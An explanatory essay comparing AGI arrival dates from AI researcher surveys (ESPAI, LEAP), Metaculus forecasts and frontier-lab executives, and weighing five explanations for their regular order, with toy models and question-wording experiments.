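# Why AI researcher surveys, forecasting platforms and lab leaders give different AGI dates, and in a regular order

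## Three sources and the order of their dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. It has no official definition, so anyone who predicts when it will arrive has a particular version in mind. Most public AGI dates come from three groups. AI researchers answer surveys. Volunteers forecast on websites such as Metaculus, which pools their estimates. The heads of companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, name years in interviews and essays.

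Surveyed researchers usually give the latest dates for AGI, forecasting platforms give earlier ones, and company heads give the earliest. The dates differ by years and sometimes by decades. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the first results of one expert panel, contrasts industry leaders who predicted human-level AI by 2026–2029 with the panel, which expected it later. To explain this order, it helps to know how each group arrived at its date and what event it was predicting.

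### How each source produces a date

The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The research project AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and presents the latest round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For that round, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI research venues, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026). About one in ten replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

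AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) describes the 2023 survey procedure, which differs little from the other rounds. The invitation doesn't mention the topic, so that it doesn't attract only people with strong views on AI timelines. Each respondent gets a random selection of questions, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Each respondent sees the date questions in only one of two forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years form, they estimate the chance of the milestone being reached within a given number of years. The team then fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and takes the year in which the average reaches 50% as the forecast. The forecast is not updated until the next round.

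The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is also a survey, but it questions the same people repeatedly. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. The wave on AGI ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

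Metaculus takes forecasts continuously rather than in rounds. Anyone with an account can spread their probability over future dates, earn points for accuracy, and change their forecast as often as they like. The site combines the forecasts into a running estimate that gives more weight to recent ones. One of its questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020 and was set to close on 1 January 2200.

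Each question has written rules for settling it. Under an older wording of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the question resolves on either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The question resolves to the date when someone first described the system in public, even if the judgement comes much later.

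Lab leaders follow no set procedure when they give a date. An executive answers an interviewer or writes an essay, chooses the name and meaning of the milestone, and often says "could" where a forecaster would have to give a number. No rule determines afterwards whether the prediction came true. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. He gave the early end of his expected range and no central estimate, though readers often treat 2026 as his central estimate.

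Other dates are targets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that his company would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, TechCrunch reported. His statement is partly a forecast and partly a plan, because his own staff were building the product.

### What a median date leaves out

A median date is the year by which a person or group thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived. Surveys and platforms both report medians, and newspapers tend to print only the median. It is a poor summary because the forecast distributions are very wide.

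In the 2016 round of ESPAI, the median answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put a 10% chance of full automation of labour 50 years away, a 50% chance 100 years away and a 90% chance 200 years away. Quoting only "a hundred years" reports the median correctly but leaves out a spread of 150 years. For the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines outperform people at every task. A researcher who gives the 2047 date does not contradict an executive who says such AI "could" arrive in 2027, because they are naming different points on what might be the same probability curve.

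A group's median also hides disagreement within the group. The background text of the older Metaculus question cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers put the date of 50% probability at 2040 or earlier, while a fifth put it at 2100 or later.

Then there is the matter of "never", or at least "not this century". In LEAP's case this changes the headline date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, on the panel's definition. Only on the condition that this happens do the experts put the median at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To drop the condition, multiply:

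- chance of AGI by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40
- chance of AGI by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

The unconditional 50% point therefore lies between those two years, at about 2057 if the probability rises evenly over that period. This is a rough estimate, because the 80% and the 2050 are separate panel medians and possibly no single expert gave both. Still, the date most people quote from LEAP is some years earlier than the date the panel's answers imply once doubters are included.

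The choice of average also affects the date. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a play-money market that copies one of the Metaculus questions, including its criteria. Manifold displays an expected year, 2036, while Metaculus displays a median, which falls in 2030. An expected year is a mean, and a long tail of late dates makes a mean later than a median. This may explain some of the gap between the two sites.

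### The milestones

ESPAI uses two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply. Both definitions cover manual and mental work, and both require only that the machines be feasible, not that anyone has deployed them. Respondents are asked to assume that science continues without major disruption. Researchers date FAOL 56 years later than HLMI, although the two definitions sound nearly alike.

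The label HLMI has no fixed meaning outside ESPAI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "HLMI" among participants in its forecasting exercise. But it defines the term as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes manual work such as plumbing and surgery.

Metaculus uses lists of tests. A "weakly general" AI, in the older wording, is a single system that can do four things, each of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

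- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs
- score at least 90% on puzzles that turn on what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
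- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, on less than 100 hours of play

The tests for the "first general AI system" are harder. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are told to unmask it, and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must average 90% on a large set of exam questions across many subjects, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with one answer per problem. At least some humans can do each of these. Neither list includes jobs or costs, so a system could in principle pass every test while most occupations carried on as before.

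LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with human performance in 2025. A footnote in the institute's write-up describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

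LEAP's panelists also forecast AGI indirectly, by estimating the chance that more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists and the year in which that will happen. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. On another item, the institute first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a rapid-progress scenario by 2030. After a critic known as titotal objected, it changed the sentence to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists *will say* that the world most closely matches that scenario, according to an update to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. Wladawsky-Berger's summary still has the earlier version. The AGI item does yield a probability, but it is the probability of a vote, so the date moves later if panelists expect their colleagues to be slow to agree that AGI exists.

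OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is a much weaker requirement than the "every" in the definition of HLMI, and the charter doesn't specify a test or who would judge whether a system qualifies.

Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he considers imprecise. His "powerful AI" is a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It works through a computer as a remote employee would and carries out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. Millions of copies can run at many times human speed. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. Intellectually, this is probably the most demanding milestone here, since LEAP's AGI only has to beat good professionals.

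### The latest dates

The table sets out the most recent date from each source, latest first. The dates for ESPAI, LEAP and Metaculus are medians.

| Source | When they forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, published AI researchers | December 2024 (results out September 2026) | FAOL | 2098 |
| LEAP, experts | April–May 2026 | Majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists, given that this happens before 2100 | 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) |
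| ESPAI, published AI researchers | December 2024 (results out September 2026) | HLMI | 2042 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | 26 October 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 |
| Heads of frontier AI companies | Various, up to late 2025 | "Human-level AI", each in his own sense | 2026–2029 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Possibly within one to two years, possibly much later |
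| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | 26 October 2026 | First "weakly general" AI system | September 2027 |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | "AGI", no definition given | Perhaps beginning now |

Amodei's entry comes from his essay "The Adolescence of Technology". When OpenAI released its model Astra, Brockman, the company's president, hinted that the model might begin the era of AGI, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

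The dates fall in the usual order, with researchers and experts at 2042 or later, Metaculus at 2030 for its harder question, and executives at 2029 or sooner. The order of the last two depends on which Metaculus question one uses, because the date for its "weakly general" question, 2027, falls within the executives' range.

No two rows in the table give forecasts of the same milestone made on the same day. The ESPAI answers were 22 months old when Metaculus showed the values in the table, and pooled forecasts can change a lot in much less time. On 20 June 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was February 2033, more than two years later than the October forecast. The October range for weakly general AI has a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast was made. Forecasters were in effect giving a 25% probability that a qualifying system had already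 appeared. The rules allow this because they use the date a system is first publicly described.

The mismatches also push the dates in different directions. HLMI is a harder milestone than LEAP's AGI because it covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The ESPAI researchers also answered 16 months before the LEAP panel, when most forecasters' dates were later than they are now. Both differences should make the HLMI date later than LEAP's, but it is eight years earlier. Something else separates the two groups of experts, perhaps who they are or the added step of a panel vote. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Playtech, 2026) reports a small Cybernews poll from October 2026 in which researchers gave answers much closer to those of the executives.

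## Five explanations and what each one predicts

Five explanations could account for this order, and more than one may be true. The groups may be giving dates for different events. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to join AI companies. Staff at those companies may know things that outsiders don't. Their leaders may profit from predicting early dates. Some groups may also take longer than others to react to news.

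Each explanation puts lab leaders earliest and surveyed researchers latest, so the order alone can't show which is responsible. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, pointed out that the cause affects how much weight the early dates deserve. If people who work on AGI give early dates because they know more, everyone else should listen to them, but if it's because optimists choose that line of work, others should adjust for that optimism.

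### Different questions

On this view, people can give different AGI dates without disagreeing about the future. A researcher who says 2042 and an executive who says 2028 might accept each other's dates after comparing definitions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because computer scientists usually forecast when a capability first exists, and economists forecast when it changes the economy. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, though software can spread much faster.

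Definitions can certainly produce gaps of the right size, as the 56 years between ESPAI's own two milestones show.

Executives have the most freedom to choose a definition. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks AGI has already arrived, by which he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%, so he might well give a late date under ESPAI's definition. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he was "70 to 80% there", but he meant AI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer, which leaves out physical work.

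Definitions can explain the regular order of the dates only if they differ in a consistent direction. Sarma and colleagues suggest that they might, because a forecasting platform has to write criteria that somebody can check, which makes its target narrower and easier to reach than the broad milestones in surveys. But some criteria make the target harder to reach. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises Metaculus' definition as too strict, because it includes robotics, and also as too lax, because it requires neither long projects nor new scientific ideas. If definitions explain the whole gap, it should vanish when everyone answers the same question.

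### Selection

People choose their jobs partly because of what they believe. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's AGI date as depending on both knowledge and other influences, such as general optimism. Optimists are more likely to enter AI research, and researchers who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on building it, since someone who expects AGI in sixty years has little reason to join a company founded to create it.

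A toy model shows how large the effect could be. In this model, each AI researcher has a median wait, the number of years until their median date. The median of these waits across the field is 18 years, the distance from ESPAI's December 2024 answers to its 2042 date. The waits follow a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1, so a researcher is as likely to expect more than double the median wait as less than half of it. The middle half of the field then expects to wait between 9 and 35 years.

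Now let the labs recruit only from the earliest fifth of researchers, all of whom expect AGI within about eight years. The typical recruit is in the middle of that fifth, at the 10th percentile of the whole field, which is 1.28 standard deviations below the centre of the bell curve:

- typical researcher: 18 years
- typical recruit: 18 × e^−1.28 ≈ 5 years
- gap: 13 years

Nobody in the model has secret knowledge or says anything untrue. The recruits hold exactly the beliefs they held before the labs hired them.

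The result holds even if the labs are less selective. If half the recruits join for the pay and are a random sample of the field, the typical recruit still expects AGI in about seven years. The result depends more on how widely researchers disagree. If the log standard deviation of their forecasts is 0.5, the typical recruit expects AGI in nine and a half years, and the gap falls to eight and a half years. Self-selection is probably stronger among founders than among employees. If founders come from the 2% of researchers with the earliest forecasts, the typical founder expects AGI in under two years.

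Selection also makes the people left behind look more sceptical, but the effect is smaller because there are more of them. In the model, the remaining four-fifths have a median wait of 23 years, five years longer than the field as a whole.

None of this settles who is right, since the recruits will have judged correctly if AGI does arrive in five years. But there is a general reason to suspect that their dates are too early. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that when rational people start from different beliefs and each chooses the action they think most likely to succeed, they tend to overestimate the chances of the action they choose. This happens because people are more likely to choose an action if they overestimate its chances. By the same logic, the founders of AGI companies should include an unusual number of people who overrate the chance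 of building AGI soon.

If selection is the cause, people should already give early dates on the day they join a lab, and sharing information with outsiders should not close the gap.

### Private information

Lab staff see results months before the public does. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. If such results regularly point to faster progress than outsiders expect, insiders should give earlier AGI dates, and outsiders should move towards those dates once the results are public. Buck estimates that working inside a lab is only about as useful for safety work as seeing two and a half months into the future, but his estimate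 is not about dating AGI. Even a short lead can change a forecast a lot if the results are surprising enough.

The difficulty is that lab leaders announce their dates, so an outsider who believes an executive knows more can move towards that date without seeing the evidence behind it.

Suppose everyone puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30%. A lab then runs a secret experiment that has a 40% chance of succeeding. Success would raise the chance of AGI by 2030 to 60%, and failure would lower it to 10%, which averages out to the original 30% (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%). The experiment succeeds, and the head of the lab says publicly that she now puts the chance at 60%. An outsider who knows what the experiment could have shown can work out from her forecast that it succeeded, without learning the details, and should move to 60% as well.

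Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen entirely different evidence. Priors are the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's current probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

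Private information alone therefore can't keep a public disagreement going for years. One of Aumann's conditions must fail, and each of the other four explanations describes a way that could happen. The two sides may be talking about different events. They may have started with different priors, as the recruits in the selection model did. Outsiders may doubt that an executive's public date is the one she believes. Or they may not yet have heard the date or thought about what it implies.

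The theorem describes ideal reasoners, and its proof relies on assumptions that Aumann's statement of it leaves out. For example, each person must know that the other revises beliefs by the rules of probability. Slightly weaker assumptions can allow people to keep disagreeing, so continued disagreement doesn't show that either side is unreasonable.

How much an outsider should update on an executive's early AGI date depends on how much more likely the executive was to name such a date if AGI is near than if it isn't. Suppose an outsider gives a 20% chance of AGI within five years (odds of 1 to 4). If lab leaders would predict AGI soon 80% of the time when it was near and 20% of the time when it wasn't, hearing the prediction multiplies those odds by four, and the outsider's 20% becomes 50%. But if they would predict it 95% of the time when AGI was near and 85% of the time when it wasn't,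 because labs attract people who believe AGI is near and that belief attracts investment, the prediction multiplies the odds by only 1.12. The 20% then becomes 22%, so a professor who hardly reacts to Sam Altman's dates may be reasoning correctly.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that much disagreement remains even when people share definitions and information. They describe people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, who reach very different views on timelines. They are summarising existing research and don't quantify the remaining disagreement, but their conclusion counts against private information as the main cause.

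### Incentives

Fortune (2025) reported that many AI researchers regard the lab leaders' dates as marketing, and the predictions help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars that investors are putting into AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, argues more bluntly in *Promises are cheap* that chief executives face no penalty for bold predictions and that journalists help them by printing the predictions without mentioning conflicts of interest or earlier misses.

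Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it is free to send and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which a better-informed speaker sends a message to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. If the speaker wants the listener to believe something slightly different from the truth, the speaker can credibly say only that the truth lies within some range. The closer their interests, the more the listener can learn.

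*Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course (2024) gives a version simple enough to illustrate with numbers of years. Suppose an executive knows exactly how long AGI will take. Outsiders know only that the wait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 years, and they want to guess it as accurately as possible. The executive would like them to believe the wait is four years shorter than it is.

He can't get this by subtracting four years from the true figure. Outsiders who know his motive will add the four years back, so he will want to subtract more, and they will add more back, until no precise figure is credible. The most he can convey is whether AGI is coming "soon" or "late", with the border at 28 years:

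- "soon" means 0 to 28 years, and outsiders guess 14
- "late" means 28 to 40 years, and outsiders guess 34

This arrangement is stable because the executive has no reason to lie. If the true wait is 28 years, he wants outsiders to believe 24, which is halfway between the two guesses, so he has no preference between the messages. If the wait is shorter, he prefers to say "soon", and if it is longer, he prefers "late". Listeners learn very little from either message.

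An executive with a smaller bias can convey more information. If he wants to shift beliefs by one year, he can credibly distinguish four ranges of dates, but if he wants to shift them by ten years or more, nothing he says is informative. "Soon" is always the vaguest message because he is tempted to send it, so he would tell listeners much more by saying that AGI was far off.

Outsiders in the model aren't fooled, because they discount what they hear. This fits reality, where executives keep naming early dates and researchers keep ignoring them. But real executives do face some consequences for being wrong. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a scale and, at the other, situations in which a speaker can hide evidence but can't fake it. An executive's forecast is somewhere in between, because journalists may quote it back to him in 2028. A released model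 that outsiders can test is much closer to the end where evidence can't be faked.

Incentives can also bias forecasts unintentionally, because people whose income depends on a belief may come to hold it sincerely. Builders also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. This would make lab leaders' dates early even if they had nothing to gain.

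Academics and forecasters have incentives too. Funding for AI research has collapsed before, after researchers promised too much, so a professor may think an early date is riskier for her reputation than a late one. But AI departments attract more money when the technology seems urgent. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with a stake in AI companies may want to distort prediction market prices, and that markets on distant questions have so little trading that a rich participant could move them. Platforms that award points for accuracy offer little reward for careful work on a question that may not resolve for decades.

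The incentives explanation, however, can be stretched to fit any statement if promises of fast progress, warnings about it and offers to slow it all count as salesmanship. In June 2026 OpenAI predicted that AI able to design its own successors would arrive by March 2028. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both just filed to sell shares to the public, and quoted Marcus dismissing the two companies' talk of slowing down as "pre-IPO marketing". In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, lists publicity, investment and regulation that hurts free competitors as motives for exaggerating AI's dangers. To test the explanation, a critic has to say beforehand which audience wants to hear which date.

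### Different speeds of updating

An old survey can make AI researchers look more sceptical than Metaculus users even if the two groups always agree. If AI progress keeps moving their shared AGI date earlier, the survey will give a later date than the current Metaculus forecast.

The lag may be large. ESPAI's median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2060 in the 2022 round, and it moved five years earlier between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. If it kept moving five years earlier each year, it would have reached about 2033 by October 2026. That would cut the gap between the researchers and Metaculus' harder question from about 12 years to about two.

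But forecasts don't always move in one direction. 80,000 Hours reports that the Metaculus median rose by two years in the year to February 2026, to 2033. By October it was back at 2030, slightly earlier than at the start of 2025. If researchers' views followed the same path, the survey's 2042 would still be roughly their view. So the age of the survey could explain most of its gap with Metaculus or almost none of it.

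Surveys can be old, and the people answering them can also be slow to update. A researcher who last thought hard about AGI in 2023 will give a 2023 answer to a survey taken today. If slow updating explains the gap, the gap should widen after surprising news, then narrow as the slower group catches up.

Updating is hard to separate from selection in past data. In 2022, superforecasters in the XPT tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s, using Metaculus' definition. In 2023, a forecasting group called Samotsvety gave about 28% by 2030, 80,000 Hours reports. Samotsvety may have expected AGI sooner because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but its members also had a much stronger interest in AI.

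### Telling the explanations apart

Grace tried to separate some of these explanations by looking at the shape of the forecasts. In a collection of public predictions, researchers working on AGI gave a median date 18 years earlier than other AI researchers. She reasoned that the planning fallacy might shorten every predicted wait by the same fraction, selection would leave mostly the early part of the wider field's distribution, and expertise might narrow the range of dates. All of these produced similar curves that roughly fitted the data, so she concluded that she couldn't learn much from the shapes.

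A better approach is to change one thing at a time and see whether the gap changes. Giving every group the same definition of AGI tests whether they were answering different questions. If the groups also answer on the same day, as members of a panel do, the age of the forecasts can't explain any gap that remains. But if the gap disappears, either the wording or the timing could have caused it.

If the gap between labs and outsiders comes only from private information, it should close once outsiders learn that information. A gap that comes from selection can remain, because people with different priors can study the same evidence and still disagree. Another test is to ask the same people for their dates before and after they join a lab. Selection predicts early dates before they join, and private information predicts that their dates move earlier afterwards. Incentives also predict that move,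 so this test can't distinguish incentives from private information.

The best evidence on whether pay explains lab insiders' early dates comes from former insiders who no longer have a financial stake. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* cites one, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. The post is about fear of AI, not about dates. If people like Kokotajlo still give early dates, pay isn't the reason, but selection could be, because the labs recruited them in the same way as their other staff.

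An executive who deliberately shades his AGI dates should give different ones to investors, to regulators and in an anonymous questionnaire. One who has sincerely persuaded himself will give the same date each time, so comparing his answers can't distinguish him from someone who already believed AGI was near when he joined the lab.

The table shows what should happen to the gap between lab leaders' and surveyed researchers' AGI dates if each explanation were the only one at work. "Incentives" here means that people deliberately shade their forecasts.

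| Test | Different questions | Selection | Private information | Incentives | Speed of updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give every group the same definition | Vanishes | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Adjust all forecasts to the same day | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Shrinks |
| Give every group the same information | Stays | Stays | Vanishes | Stays | Shrinks |
| Ask insiders who have no stake | Stays | Stays | Stays | Vanishes | Stays |
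| Change the audience | Stays | Stays | Stays | Varies | Stays |
| Ask people before and after they join a lab | No change on joining | Early before joining | Earlier after joining | Earlier after joining | No change on joining |

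## Experiments on question wording

AI Impacts runs experiments inside its survey of AI researchers by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question, so the groups differ only by chance. If two large groups then give very different dates, the difference must come from the questions.

Two of these experiments concern AGI. In one, some respondents estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, and others estimate when full automation of labour (FAOL) will. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. In the other experiment, half of the respondents name years for fixed probabilities, and the other half give probabilities for fixed years.

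### Every task and every occupation

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do the same for every occupation. HLMI should therefore arrive at the same time as FAOL or later, but in all four waves researchers dated it decades earlier than FAOL. The dates below are the years by which the researchers' combined forecast gives a 50% chance of each milestone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the dates for the first three waves, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports those for the last.

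| Wave | HLMI | FAOL | Gap | Wait for FAOL as a multiple of the wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap has shrunk since 2022, but both waits have shrunk too, and the wait for HLMI has shrunk faster. The wording therefore makes a larger proportional difference now than it did in 2016. The FAOL group then expected to wait 2.7 times as long as the HLMI group, and by 2024 it expected to wait four times as long.

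The FAOL date is also much less stable than the HLMI date. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved 28 years later, while the HLMI date moved by one year. The FAOL date then moved 48 years earlier in a single year. Researchers probably don't hold a firm view about a date that far away.

The wording makes much less difference at the early end of the forecasts. In 2023 the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of ten years. The two forecasts differ mostly in how long the milestones will take if they don't come soon.

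The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the respondents really expect AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, while the world carries on normally for generations. No individual has to hold both beliefs, because different people answered the two questions. But both groups were drawn at random from the same respondents, so both beliefs exist in the field.

### What might cause the gap

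The gap appears in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve to them. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis for AI Impacts, lists the raw medians for 2023. Among respondents who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Among those who gave probabilities, the median answer was a 30% chance of HLMI and a 2% chance of FAOL within 20 years.

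Curve-fitting affects the exact FAOL date. Respondents who gave probabilities were asked to look no more than 50 years ahead, to 2073, so their contribution to the 2116 date depends on extending their curves another 43 years.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* states that the cause of the gap is unknown. It argues that if the two questions describe the same event, the difference must be a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed the answers although the meaning stayed the same. The researchers have suggested several ways this could happen, and there is evidence about some of them.

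**Disruption.** Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the FAOL question could allow for wars or economic collapse. For this to explain the gap, though, they would need odd beliefs. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the combined HLMI forecast reached 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, and the FAOL forecast reached 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110. Suppose the two milestones are really the same, and a disruption would end AI progress for good. The share of the HLMI probability that disruption must have removed is then:

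- by 2051: 1 − 20/50 = 60%
- by 2110: 1 − 50/80 ≈ 38%

This share falls over time, although it should grow, because more time gives more chances for something to go wrong. A disruption that only delayed progress could fit the numbers better, but respondents would still have to think a long delay more likely than not, and probably few of them had one in mind.

Respondents who get the FAOL question first estimate when four jobs will be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Then they name an existing job they think will be among the last that machines could take over, so they have just pictured the hardest case when they reach the FAOL question. Psychologists call this kind of influence anchoring, in which an earlier number or example pulls later answers towards it.

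Anchoring on the last job can't be the whole explanation, because researchers gave even a single job a later date than HLMI. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia put HLMI 30 years away and the automation of AI research 109 years away. Those with North American degrees put them 74 and 124 years away. HLMI covers every task, including AI research, so the automation of AI research should not come later.

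The January 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests, based on experience testing the questions, that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The answers about AI researchers count against this, since AI research needs little manual skill. So do the jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last to be automated. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and a group covering arts, media and sport (39). Some of these jobs involve manual work, but respondents mostly seem to have pictured mentally difficult work.

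**Adoption.** The preprint also suggested that respondents may take "full automation of labour" (FAOL) to mean that employers have replaced their workers, although the question tells them to think about feasibility, not adoption. The phrase sounds like a description of the economy. Sarma and colleagues, in their report on AGI forecasts, describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and researchers filling in a short survey can read it that way too. This explanation also fits the late dates for automating AI research, because some respondents may have been predicting when labs would stop employing people like them.

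Respondents may think of a task as something short and well defined, such as folding laundry, and of an occupation as also requiring someone to decide what needs doing. If so, the questions describe different events, and the gap between the answers isn't a framing effect. Full automation of labor (FAOL) might then be closer to what many people mean by AGI.

The published journal version drops the suggestions about physical work and adoption, and says only that participants may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the team does, or that other differences between the questions mattered. Portfolio reports that the team still found the size of the gap unclear in the 2024 wave, but thought definitions and wording might explain part of it. A direct test would be to ask the same people both questions and see whether they notice the conflict.

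Another 2023 result suggests that the HLMI date is closer than the FAOL date to what researchers expect when they think about their own work. The team asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending those rates of progress gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 they gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. The calculation ignores any speeding up, which would make the estimate too long, but reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them, which would make it too short.

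### Asking for years or for probabilities

The two forms of answer should produce the same forecast. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years can answer "20 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50%, or "50%" when asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years.

People who give probabilities for fixed years sound much more sceptical than people who name years. In Adamczewski's table of raw answers, the median respondent who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance at only 30% within 20 years, and reached 50% at 40 years. After curve-fitting, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts the two 50% forecasts at 17 and 34 years, or about 2040 and 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines both groups' answers, weighted equally because the team doesn't know which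 form of the question is more accurate.

The same thing happens with much more ordinary milestones. The median respondent said 50% when asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among respondents who gave the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found an even larger effect in a survey of researchers from late 2019. People who named years for fixed probabilities gave waits 57% shorter than people who gave probabilities for fixed years. In a statistical model that included respondents' backgrounds and the survey's design, only the form of the question significantly predicted the expected wait.

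One possible reason is that sceptics can answer one form more easily than the other. Someone who thinks HLMI will never happen can answer 0% when asked about the next ten years, and at least 15% of respondents gave that answer. When asked for the year of a 90% chance, the same person has to make up a number. Some people entered enormous ones, so the average answer for HLMI was about 457,000 years, although the median was 50. But a sceptic who enters 100 is hard to distinguish from someone with a moderate view.

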